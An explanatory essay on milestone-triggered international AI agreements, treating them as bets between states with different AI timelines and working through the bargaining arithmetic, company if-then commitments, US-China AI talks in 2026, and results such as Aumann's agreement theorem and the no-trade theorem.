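# Milestone-triggered international AI agreements as bets between states with different timelines

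## What a milestone-triggered agreement is and where the idea comes from

A milestone-triggered agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty or pledge between states whose restrictions start only when AI reaches a level that the parties chose in advance. Suppose two rival states sign a treaty today under which both will stop every training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size once any AI model in either country passes an agreed test, such as running a laboratory's whole AI research programme for six months with no human help. The first state's advisers expect a model to pass within two years. The second state's advisers expect it to take about twenty, and some doubt it will ever happen. Both states can still sign, because the first thinks the halt will come in time to matter and the second thinks it will probably never have to stop.

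No states have publicly signed a milestone-triggered agreement on AI as of December 2026. So far there are only proposals, which draw on related promises that AI companies began making in 2023.

### The five parts

The drafters of such an agreement have to settle five things: the indicator, the threshold, who judges whether it has been met, the restriction that follows, and the terms of exit. If they leave any of these vague, the states will have to settle it later, when one side can already see that it is losing.

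The indicator is the quantity or finding that the parties watch. Most of the discussion is about two candidates, training compute and capability tests. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running without pause for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs get less from the same chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data. This total is easy to confuse with the speed chip makers advertise, which is a rate per second. A slow cluster running for a year can use as much training compute as a fast one running for a month.

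A capability test measures what the finished model can do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would give some people with no relevant training the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, then count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing the weapon. Testers can instead have volunteers do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model a set of biology and chemistry questions, which is quick. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very probably not dangerous in this way, but one that passes may or may not be.

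An agreement can also use compute to define what states must do. In the imagined treaty, the indicator is a test result, and compute only determines which training runs must stop.

The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the restrictions start. For compute it is a number. For a capability it is a description of what the model can do. In Karnofsky's version, the model's advice must give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no expertise in the field a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Drafters can deliberately set the threshold early, so that the trigger fires (the crossing becomes official) when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer.

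The parties then need a way to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. They could leave the decision to a joint commission, a panel of outside experts, or each government separately, or they could adopt a fixed rule that leaves no room for discretion. A fixed rule is more feasible for a FLOP count than for a test of a model's weapons advice, because people will argue about whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, or whether the model had merely memorised similar questions.

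The restriction is what stops or changes once the trigger fires, and for whom. It might cover training above a certain size, the public release of models, or how a developer stores a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need to copy them to run it.

The exit terms cover both the restriction ending for everybody, because a set period has run out or the parties agree that the danger has passed, and a single party leaving. Karnofsky describes company promises with an "escape clause" that lets a company drop its safeguards if a rival without such safeguards is close to building a more capable model. A treaty between rivals needs some provision for the same situation, and a state that signs without one risks its position by accepting a halt with no end.

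Two simpler kinds of agreement show what these parts are for. A ban that binds at once restricts both sides from the first day, so a state that thinks the danger is decades off has to give up decades of useful training. A ban that starts on a calendar date, say 1 January 2030, postpones the restriction, but the date may fall years before or after the dangerous model appears. A dated ban needs no indicator, threshold or judge, because nobody can dispute what day it is. Tying the restriction to a milestone makes it start when the technology arrives, but the parties may then disagree about the indicator, the threshold and the judge.

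### Timelines

In AI policy, a "timeline" is someone's beliefs about when AI will reach a given capability. The same person may have different timelines for different capabilities, expecting expert-level hacking next year and a fully automated laboratory in 2040. A careful timeline gives probabilities for different dates, such as a 30 percent chance by 2028 and a 70 percent chance by 2035, though in conversation people shorten this to "short" or "long".

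A state has no beliefs of its own, and its intelligence service, finance ministry and leading AI companies may forecast differently. A state's timeline here means the forecast its negotiators act on. The early-expecting state is the one whose negotiators think the trigger will fire soon, and the late-expecting state is the one whose negotiators think it will fire late or never.

### From company promises to treaties

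The form of the deal comes from the "if-then commitments" used in industry. Karnofsky summarises these as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer delays release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, under the name "responsible scaling policies", and the first companies published such policies late that year. The British government put the idea on the programme of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, explored a similar idea in Beijing.

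By September 2024 three leading developers had detailed frameworks, which can reasonably be compared on the five parts. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It pledged to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to keep developing only those that scored high or below. Anthropic defined "AI safety levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter security required at each level. It pledged to pause if it could not meet a level's requirements. Google DeepMind named the capability levels that worried it but left the matching safeguards to be decided case by case, so its framework had an indicator and a threshold but only an outline of a restriction. In all three frameworks, the company itself judged whether a threshold had been crossed. Two of the companies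 planned to involve their boards in key decisions and mentioned commissioning outside audits, but no outsider could make that judgment.

The promise spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed a set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds of intolerable risk, with input from the company's home government where appropriate, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If safeguards could not do that, the signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Karnofsky's paper followed in September. Karnofsky credited the name "if-then commitment" to an earlier paper, but presented such commitments as something regulators could enforce too. He also remarked that they might appeal both to people who expect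 the dangerous capability imminently and to people who expect it very late or never, which is an early form of the treaty idea.

The companies' promises have had mixed results since then. One was triggered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Because of the buffer, the safeguards took effect even though Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. The promises to stop have held up less well. In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Neither company needed anyone's consent, because a company can rewrite a promise made to the public at large whenever keeping it becomes too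 burdensome.

Karnofsky had expected this sort of trouble. He argued that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would need regulation and "likely even international coordination". A company writes an escape clause because it cannot bind its rivals, and a national law has the same gap if the rivals are abroad. The idea was therefore extended from companies to states, and researchers have since drafted a number of proposals for agreements between them.

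The imagined treaty differs from the company commitments in three ways. Under a company commitment, a company adds safeguards to its own model when that model shows the capability, and everyone else carries on. Under the treaty, training stops in both countries when a model in either one passes the test, so a state can lose the bet because of its rival's success. Companies also usually promised safeguards first and a halt only where those were missing, whereas the treaty goes straight to the halt. Finally, each state has a counterparty that can object if it tries to rewrite the terms. This is the main reason to think that a treaty could hold where the company pledges gave way, although it assumes that the objecting state has some way to put pressure on the other.

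### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two states whose signatures would matter most, have only recently begun to talk about AI again. Their last official dialogue on it took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Two years later, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a new one, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

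The agreement took shape during Xi's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September 2026. The two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AI is one of eight items in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passage in the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), matches the Chinese one almost word for word, except that it uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both passages. Neither passage sets a level of compute or capability at which anything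 would start or stop.

The incident channel is the closest thing in it to a trigger, since an event would prompt one government to act. But that government would only warn the other, with no restriction attached, and nobody has publicly defined the event. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that both points were still unclear and that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel.

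According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the dialogue, said in November that the United States and China would share methods of testing AI. Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, an item that EconoTimes did not find in China's public summary. Shared testing methods would give the two governments part of what they need for a milestone indicator, but the governments would still be a long way from agreeing on what to do in response to a result.

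Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The public evidence for this understanding is thin and rests on Bessent's interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general line about human control but does not mention military decisions. By 28 November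 neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

As Bessent described it, the understanding applies now, regardless of what AI can do. It is a narrow version of the immediate ban, with no indicator or threshold. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

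## How different forecasts let both sides accept the same deal

Trump and Xi have not had to compare forecasts to reach their understandings so far. In a milestone-triggered agreement, how much a state thinks it is promising depends on when it expects the milestone to be reached.

Only some milestone-triggered deals are bets. Whether a deal is one depends on what the state with the later forecast would want if that forecast proved wrong and the dangerous capability arrived in three years. It might be glad to have a halt ready, in which case the two states want the same thing and disagree only about when they will need it. Or it might regret having signed, because the halt suits its rival and hurts its own programme, in which case the deal is a bet that one of them loses when the trigger fires.

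### When both states would want the halt

In a simple example, a treaty runs for five years, during which the capability either arrives or does not. A halt in force is worth +50 to each state if the capability has arrived, because it averts a danger to both, and −30 if it has not, because both give up useful training for no benefit. Having no agreement is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary. The early-expecting state puts the chance of arrival at 80 percent, and the late-expecting state puts it at 20 percent.

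| | Early-expecting state | Late-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = +34 | 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 30 = −14 |
| Halt when the trigger fires | 0.8 × 50 = +40 | 0.2 × 50 = +10 |

The late-expecting state refuses an immediate halt and accepts the triggered one, and the early-expecting state likes the triggered one slightly better too. By these numbers an immediate halt pays only for a state that puts the chance above 37.5 percent, whereas the triggered halt pays at any chance above zero. (The sums leave out the cost of an immediate halt in the months before the capability arrives, which would make the trigger look better still.)

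The disagreement adds nothing to the gains here. If both states put the chance at 50 percent, an immediate halt would be worth 10 to each and a triggered one would be worth 25. The trigger helps because it spares each state a needless halt. With a trigger, the two governments can also stop arguing about whose forecast is right, since that no longer affects whether either should sign.

Karnofsky made a similar argument in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He called if-then commitments "an appealing compromise" because people who think the weapons-advice capability is coming soon would expect important safeguards, while doubters would expect to do little more than run tests. He argued that the two groups need not agree on whether the danger is near, "only that certain situations would require certain risk mitigations if they came to pass".

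Karnofsky provisionally assumed a version of the commitment whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That premise is easier to accept for safeguards than for a halt. Two rival governments may agree that a model that can teach novices to build weapons needs safeguards, but still disagree about whether a model that can automate research is a danger or an advantage.

Monitoring the indicator reduces what each state gains from the deal. If it takes 5 units from each, the gain of the state that expects the capability late falls from 10 to 5, and a state that puts the chance below 10 percent does better by staying out. Inspecting a rival's laboratories would probably cost much more than a company spends on testing its own model, and would expose more secrets. The compromise therefore suits governments that expect the capability late much better than those that expect it never to arrive. The latter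 expect no benefit from the halt but would still have to help monitor the indicator, so they need another reason to sign.

These calculations all assume that the trigger fires exactly when the capability arrives. If the trigger could miss the capability, the early-expecting state would prefer an immediate halt once it put the chance of a miss above 15 percent, but the late-expecting state would refuse one. The late-expecting state worries more about false alarms. If the trigger never missed but could give false alarms, this state would reject the deal once it put the chance of one, in a world without the capability, above about 42 percent. So even states that want the same halt will disagree about the threshold, with the early-expecting state wanting a sensitive trigger and the late-expecting state a strict one.

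### When only one state would want it

Now suppose the late-expecting state would not want the halt even if the capability arrived. Its leaders may think their laboratories can handle the danger, or they may be counting on the new models for a military advantage. The halt is worth *b* to the early-expecting state and −*c* to the late-expecting state. The early-expecting state puts the chance that the trigger fires at *pE*, and the late-expecting state puts it at *pL*.

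The late-expecting state will not sign for nothing, because the treaty can only hurt it. The early-expecting state has to offer something on signature, a payment *t*. It will pay anything less than the benefit it expects, which is *pE* × *b*. The late-expecting state will accept anything more than the cost it expects, *pL* × *c*. A deal is possible when there is room between the two:

*pL* × *c* < *t* < *pE* × *b*

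If *b* = 60 and *c* = 100, and the forecasts are still 80 and 20 percent, the late-expecting state will sign for anything above 20 and the early-expecting state will pay up to 48. If they settle at the midpoint of 34, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Early-expecting state | Late-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 60 − 34 = +26 | 34 − 100 = −66 |
| Trigger does not fire | −34 | +34 |
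| Average, by its own forecast | +14 | +14 |

Each government expects to gain 14 from the deal. But one state loses 40 more from the halt than the other gains, so together they lose 40 if the trigger fires and gain nothing if it does not. They can agree only because their forecasts differ. If both put the chance of the trigger firing at 50 percent, one would pay at most 30 and the other would demand at least 50. They would also fail to agree at any other shared probability above zero.

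A deal is possible only if the ratio of the two forecasts is large enough. Rearranging the condition gives *pE* / *pL* > *c* / *b*, so here the early-expecting state must think the trigger more than 1.67 times as likely as its rival does. Forecasts of 90 and 60 percent are 30 points apart, but their ratio is only 1.5, so they allow no deal. Forecasts of 3 and 1 percent have a ratio of 3 and do allow one, although the payment would be tiny, between 1 and 1.8.

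The philosopher William MacAskill sketched a plan, in a note for the research organisation Forethought, under which the United States would pause AI development and call an international convention once AI progress crossed an agreed point. A reader's comment under the note made a similar point to the one above. It predicted that many people would see such a treaty as a waste of time, but that some countries might concede more than usual because they expected never to have to honour the concessions. Under the condition above, a state that puts the chance of the trigger at 20 percent will accept a halt that costs it up to 170 in return for a payment of 34. At 5 percent it will accept a cost of up to 680, and at 1 percent up to 3,400. The state that expects the trigger early should be wary of such a bargain, because a government has a strong reason to break its promise when the halt would cost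 it far more than it was paid.

The early-expecting state could pay at the end of the treaty instead of up front, and only if the trigger has not fired. The late-expecting state would then accept as little as 25, because it thinks it will very probably be paid, and the early-expecting state would promise up to 240, because it thinks it will very probably not have to pay. This range of acceptable payments is far wider than when the payment is made up front. The drawback is that the early-expecting state has to honour the promise years later, after losing the bet and perhaps under a government that never signed the treaty.

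A halt also imposes a large loss on the state that stakes it. If the late-expecting state could instead hand over something worth 60 to its rival and lose only 60 by doing so, it would sign for as little as 12. Staking an AI halt makes sense only if the early-expecting state wants the halt itself and would not accept a substitute.

### What one state can pay another

Companies would pay *t* in money. Two rival powers could do the same, but they would more likely use chips, trade concessions or information, each of which would change the bet differently.

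Chips are the most awkward of these. A state that controls the export of advanced AI chips can offer to loosen its controls, and a rival short of chips would value this highly. But the rival can use the chips to train larger models. The exporting state would then be speeding up the development of the kind of dangerous model it wanted protection from, and it could not take the chips back if the deal collapsed.

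Trade concessions have no such direct effect on AI. The United States and China already bargain over tariffs at the summits where they discuss AI, so they would not need a new forum to link the two. However, a government can quickly restore a tariff it has cut. This gives the state that cut it some leverage if the late-expecting state breaks its promise, but it also means the late-expecting state cannot be sure of keeping the concession.

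Compensating a rival with information can remove the difference in forecasts that makes the deal possible. Suppose the early-expecting state offers its rival access to its laboratories' test results, and those results are the reason it expects the trigger soon. Seeing them leads the rival to raise its own estimate. Once that estimate passes 48 percent, the least the rival will accept rises above 48, the most the early-expecting state will offer, and no deal is possible. When both states would want the halt if the danger were real, the same disclosure helps, because a late-expecting state that becomes more worried gains more from signing.

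### Being ahead or behind

Whether a halt helps or hurts a state depends largely on who is ahead when the halt begins. A halt on all large training runs keeps the leader ahead, at least if both states obey, but a follower that evades the halt by training in secret or stealing the leader's model weights can close the gap.

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill responded to several objections to a pause, assuming that the United States is the front-runner. To the objection that a country which can "get all the power by charging ahead" will not want to pause, he answered that a pause lowers the chance that rivals will steal model weights, cut off supplies or strike first. He added that political leaders may be uneasy about a change that could undermine them. To the objection that a pause gives countries that are behind an extra month for theft, he replied that they would gain more by joining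 the convention. He conceded that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months.

That answer is more convincing for a short pause than for a long one. MacAskill proposed a one-month pause, in which a leader would lose about a month of its lead at worst. The halt in the imagined treaty has no fixed end, so the leader could lose its whole lead to a follower that cheats, which makes *c* much larger.

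Whether a state wants an early trigger depends on both its position and its timeline. A follower that expects the capability soon has the most to gain, because an early halt stops its rival before a small gap becomes decisive. A leader that expects the capability late will ask for little in return for its consent, because it does not think it is giving up much. This pair would be the easiest to bring to an agreement, which would be a bet of the second kind.

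A deal is harder to reach when the leader expects the capability soon and the follower expects it late. The leader then expects its own model to set off the trigger, which would stop its programme when its advantage is greatest. It has reason to want an early halt only if it fears the capability more than it wants the lead. The follower is counting on having years to catch up. It will insist on a high threshold, because a low one could leave it permanently in second place. It would probably ask for chips, which this leader would be least willing to give.

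States also cannot be sure who will be ahead when the trigger is met. The further off a government thinks the trigger is, the less it can predict from its current position who will be ahead then, so a lead today gives it less reason to refuse a halt.

### Why an efficient agreement contains a bet

Economists first studied deals of this general kind among insurers that trade parts of their risks with each other. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) showed that such a market can have a price at which supply equals demand. But if every company takes that price and does the best it can, the result is generally not Pareto optimal, meaning that some company could do better without another doing worse. The companies have to negotiate to reach a Pareto-optimal result. Two governments discussing a halt have no market price, so they have to negotiate too.

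When everyone shares the same forecast, the efficient arrangement contains no bets. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) reviews this result, the "mutuality principle", under which every member's share rises and falls with the total. People who differ only in how much risk they can tolerate will split gains and losses unevenly, but they will all gain in good times and lose in bad ones.

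Different forecasts change this, because each state will give up something in the outcomes it thinks unlikely to get more in the outcomes it thinks likely. Suppose two states have 100 units to divide after the five years, and each cares about proportional changes in its share, so that going from 20 to 40 matters as much as going from 40 to 80. If they shared a forecast and had equal bargaining power, they would split the total 50–50 whatever happened. If instead one state thinks the capability has an 80 percent chance of arriving and the other thinks 20 percent, the efficient deal gives the first state 80 units if it arrives and 20 if it does not, and the other state gets the rest. By its own forecast, each state finds this as good as a guaranteed 61 units. The size of the bet is limited because neither state will risk ending up with nothing.

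Robert Wilson analysed such groups in 1968 under the name "syndicates". The members of a syndicate decide together and share the result, though they may differ in both their forecasts and their appetite for risk. Wilson asked when a syndicate behaves like a single decision-maker with one set of preferences and one forecast. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result and showed that a linear sharing rule is sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to behave this way. Such a rule gives each member a fixed fraction of the total plus or minus a fixed sum.

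Even then, the group's forecast depends on its members' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs, as Aase notes, so it is not a neutral average. If two governments acted as a syndicate with a single forecast date for the arrival of advanced AI, that date would partly reflect which of them was more willing to take risks.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) extends the argument from a single bet to a long series of decisions. Two parties, who may be nations, build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about what it will encounter. Critch proved that an efficient plan for the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs predicted events better. After each observation, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened. If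 two states start with equal weights and the trigger fires after one gave it an 80 percent chance and the other 20 percent, the weights move to 4 to 1 in favour of the first state. If the first state had given the next event a 60 percent chance and the second had given it 90 percent, the ratio falls to about 2.7 to 1 when that event happens.

The weights change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. They determine how far the machine acts on each party's wishes, so a party that forecasts well gets more of what it wants. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change.

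*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result, names treaties as one application, and illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

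A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's wishes cannot match this bet. If the weights are fairly even, it always cuts the cake in half, and otherwise it favours the same person whatever the colour. The bet also produces less total value than an even split, because a whole cake is worth 30 to one person and two halves are worth 40 in total. The halt in which one state loses 100 and the other gains 60 also reduces the total, and both states accept it only because each expects to win.

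Neither paper settles how real governments would reach such a plan. Both assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them, which Critch calls unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other has not. An efficient plan could also serve one party and ignore the other, so each state has to compare the deal with what it could get on its own. Each also has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. And a machine that both parties have built will keep carrying out the plan after the bet is settled, but a government that lost the bet may not.

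### What happens at the negotiating table

Negotiation teachers have a version of the theory drawn from business. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, the online companion to a 2003 textbook, Raiffa writes that "differences beget joint gains". Raiffa's main example is an oil prospector, Mr George, who needs an investor, Mr Lloyd, to help pay for drilling. They agree on what each of five outcomes would be worth, from a loss of $70,000 for a dry hole to a gain of $200,000, but not on how likely each outcome is. George gives the $200,000 strike a 10 percent chance and Lloyd gives it 5 percent. George puts the chance that they abandon the site after a bad seismic test, losing $20,000, at 13 percent, and Lloyd puts it at 20 percent.

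Those two disagreements are enough for a trade. Lloyd could give George an extra $10,000 if there is a big strike, and George could cover an extra $5,000 of the loss if they abandon the site. By his own forecast, George gains $1,000 on average from the first change and loses $650 on the second. By Lloyd's forecast, Lloyd loses $500 on the first and gains $1,000 on the second. Each expects to come out ahead, even though the trade adds no oil. Raiffa also describes cases in which no fixed price suits both a buyer and a seller, but they can agree on one that depends on a future event.

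Besides disagreement about the odds, Raiffa lists differences in the parties' willingness to take risks and in how much they value money now over money later. A state's reasons for accepting a deal may therefore have little to do with its forecast. A government that cares little about anything after the next election would ask for little in return for a promise about 2040, even if it expected the trigger to fire in 2035.

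Contracts of this type are common in some areas of business, such as pay that rises with a company's share price. *Contingent contract*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a building contractor who promises to finish on time. The client can ask for a large discount if the work is late, and a contractor whose estimate is honest should be willing to agree. The guide lists self-enforcement as an advantage of such contracts, since the parties do not have to renegotiate when something unexpected happens. But that advantage depends on courts, and Raiffa's oil example likewise assumes contracts that are inviolable "both in law and in the intent of the protagonists". Two nuclear powers cannot assume either.

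The parties may fail to reach a deal even when an acceptable one exists. In Raiffa's example, George and Lloyd keep their forecasts confidential. The two states in the second numerical example would have good reason to do the same, or to lie. If the early-expecting state falsely claimed that the trigger had a 40 percent chance, it would refuse to pay more than 24. If the late-expecting state also claimed 40 percent, to look reluctant, it would demand at least 40. The talks would break down even though any payment between 20 and 48 would suit both.

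How negotiators approach the talks also matters. In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) argued that negotiators build a contingent agreement, which they describe as a bet on a future event, when they treat the talks as a problem to solve together and thoroughly explore how to use their differences. They predicted that negotiators would be less likely to work this way when their concern for the relationship with the other side was out of balance with the pressure to answer for the result. They varied both factors in two experiments. In one, participants negotiated a deal in which joint gains were possible, and the researchers recorded whether they reached a contingent agreement and how much they gained together. The other used a written scenario. The results of both supported the prediction.

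These were experiments on individuals, so they are weak evidence about governments. If the pattern carries over, negotiators from rival powers are poorly placed to find such a deal, because they answer to suspicious superiors and legislatures and may have hardly any relationship with their counterparts. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 might help build those relationships if the same officials kept meeting. It would do little about suspicion at home, because an official who proposes a halt that the other side expects never to happen still has to explain why the other side was so ready to agree.

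## When accepting the bet is a mistake

An official who finds the other government eager to sign should ask why. That government may read the same evidence differently, or it may have private evidence. If it has private evidence, its eagerness is a clue about when the milestone will be reached, and a state that ignores the clue may accept terms it should have refused.

Signing is a mistake when the state would have refused the deal after thinking properly about what it already knew, including the fact that its rival wanted to sign. Losing the bet is not enough to show this, since a state that gives the trigger a 20 percent chance and then sees it fire may have reasoned well and been unlucky. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper on lasting deals made before AI transforms the world, similarly distinguishes regretting how a deal turned out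 from realising that the reasoning behind it was flawed.

### What an offer reveals

In the earlier example, the early-expecting state put the chance of the trigger firing at 80 percent, and the late-expecting state put it at 20 percent. The halt was worth 60 to the early-expecting state and would cost the late-expecting state 100, so both expected to gain from any payment between 20 and 48.

Suppose the late-expecting state now thinks about the offer itself. It reckons that its rival would propose the treaty with probability 0.9 if the trigger were near, because the rival's laboratories would have seen the signs, and with probability 0.3 if it were not, because governments propose treaties for all sorts of reasons. By Bayes' rule its new estimate is

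(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43 percent.

The least the state should accept rises from 20 to about 43, so the range of acceptable payments shrinks from 20–48 to about 43–48. If it had accepted 34, the midpoint of the old range, it should have expected to lose about 9.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If the state that expects the milestone later put the second probability at 0.24 instead of 0.3, its estimate would rise above 48 percent and no payment would be acceptable to both states. If it thought the rival equally likely to make the offer either way, its estimate would stay at 20 percent. A government that has proposed the same treaty every year therefore reveals little by proposing it again.

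The early-expecting state should also learn from its rival's willingness to accept. Suppose it thinks the rival would accept a payment of 45 with probability 0.4 if the trigger were near and 0.8 if it were not. If the rival accepts, the early-expecting state should lower its estimate that the trigger is near from 80 to 67 percent, which reduces the most it should pay from 48 to 40. The rival wants at least 43, so no payment would then suit both states.

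When both states would want the halt if the danger were real, an offer that alarms the state receiving it helps, just as sharing test results does. A state that had expected the milestone to come late, and raised its estimate from 20 to 43 percent, would value the triggered halt at 21 instead of 10 and would even accept an immediate halt.

### Why two rational parties should not bet on private information

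In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability a person holds before seeing their particular evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

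Suppose two governments both put the chance that the trigger will be met at 50 percent. One then sees test results that raise its estimate to 80, and the other sees disappointing results at home that lower its estimate to 20. If both announce their new figures, the second government can work out that the first saw evidence favouring the trigger by 4 to 1, and the first can work out that the second saw evidence of 4 to 1 against it. If the two sets of evidence are independent, they cancel out and both governments return to 50 percent without sharing any documents. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

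Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the reasoning from opinions to deals. Their "no-trade theorem" has four main assumptions:

- Before any private evidence arrives, the parties have already made every trade that would benefit them all, so nobody still needs insurance, for example.
- The parties agree on how to read evidence. They may disagree about how likely the trigger is, but they agree on how likely a given test result would be if the trigger were near, and if it were not.
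- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- When they make a deal, it is common knowledge that the deal is possible and that everyone finds it acceptable.

Under these conditions private evidence cannot give the parties a reason to trade. If everyone strictly dislikes risk, they will not trade at all.

The treaty example illustrates the proof. At a payment of 34, the early-expecting state signs only if it puts the chance of the trigger above 57 percent (34/60), and the late-expecting state signs only if it puts the chance below 34 percent (34/100). Each state's estimate already takes into account that the other is willing to sign. Suppose both states have the same prior, and consider all the situations in which both would sign. The early-expecting state's estimate is above 57 percent in every one, so the overall chance of the trigger across these situations must be above 57 percent. The late-expecting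 state's estimate is below 34 percent in every one, so the same overall chance must be below 34 percent. Both can't be true, so there is no situation in which both would sign.

Reaching this conclusion takes more than thinking one step ahead. Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two people consider a one-dollar bet that each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Each sees that the other would accept in every situation that still seems possible, and concludes that they learn nothing from the other's acceptance. They need several more rounds of this reasoning to realise that the bet could go ahead in only one situation, in which the odds are even. Government negotiators may well stop reasoning before that point.

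The first assumption of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem fails when two states disagree for reasons other than private evidence and have never bet on it, because they have not yet made every trade that both would expect to benefit from. The theorem therefore does not rule out that first bet. Whether signing is a mistake depends on where the gap between 80 and 20 percent comes from. If private information explains all of it, at least one side is making a mistake by signing. If it comes from different priors, meaning that it would remain after a full exchange of evidence, both sides can sign without a flaw in their reasoning.

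People disagree about how common different priors are. Cowen and Hanson argue from Aumann's theorem that people who meet its conditions cannot honestly disagree. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point to the huge volume of trade in financial markets, which is hard to explain unless traders have different beliefs. But people may also trade because they fail to ask why someone is willing to sell to them.

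### The same argument about war

Political scientists have debated a similar puzzle. The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed many wars to mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well by fighting, so neither will settle. Fey and Ramsay (2007) objected in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational leaders would see through their own optimism.

They illustrated the objection with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small cost. A player who ignored the other's choice would agree with a 4 or more. But if Bob does this, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can reason the same way, so Alice cannot win with a 5 either. Both are then willing to play only with a 6, which would end in a tie and leave each of them out the cost of playing, so they never play.

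Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers any situation in which war happens only if both states choose it, either can settle instead, and the states lose more by fighting than by settling. If the states share a prior and the outbreak of war is a public event, they will not go to war out of mutual optimism. The result holds even if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice it. It can fail if the states have different priors.

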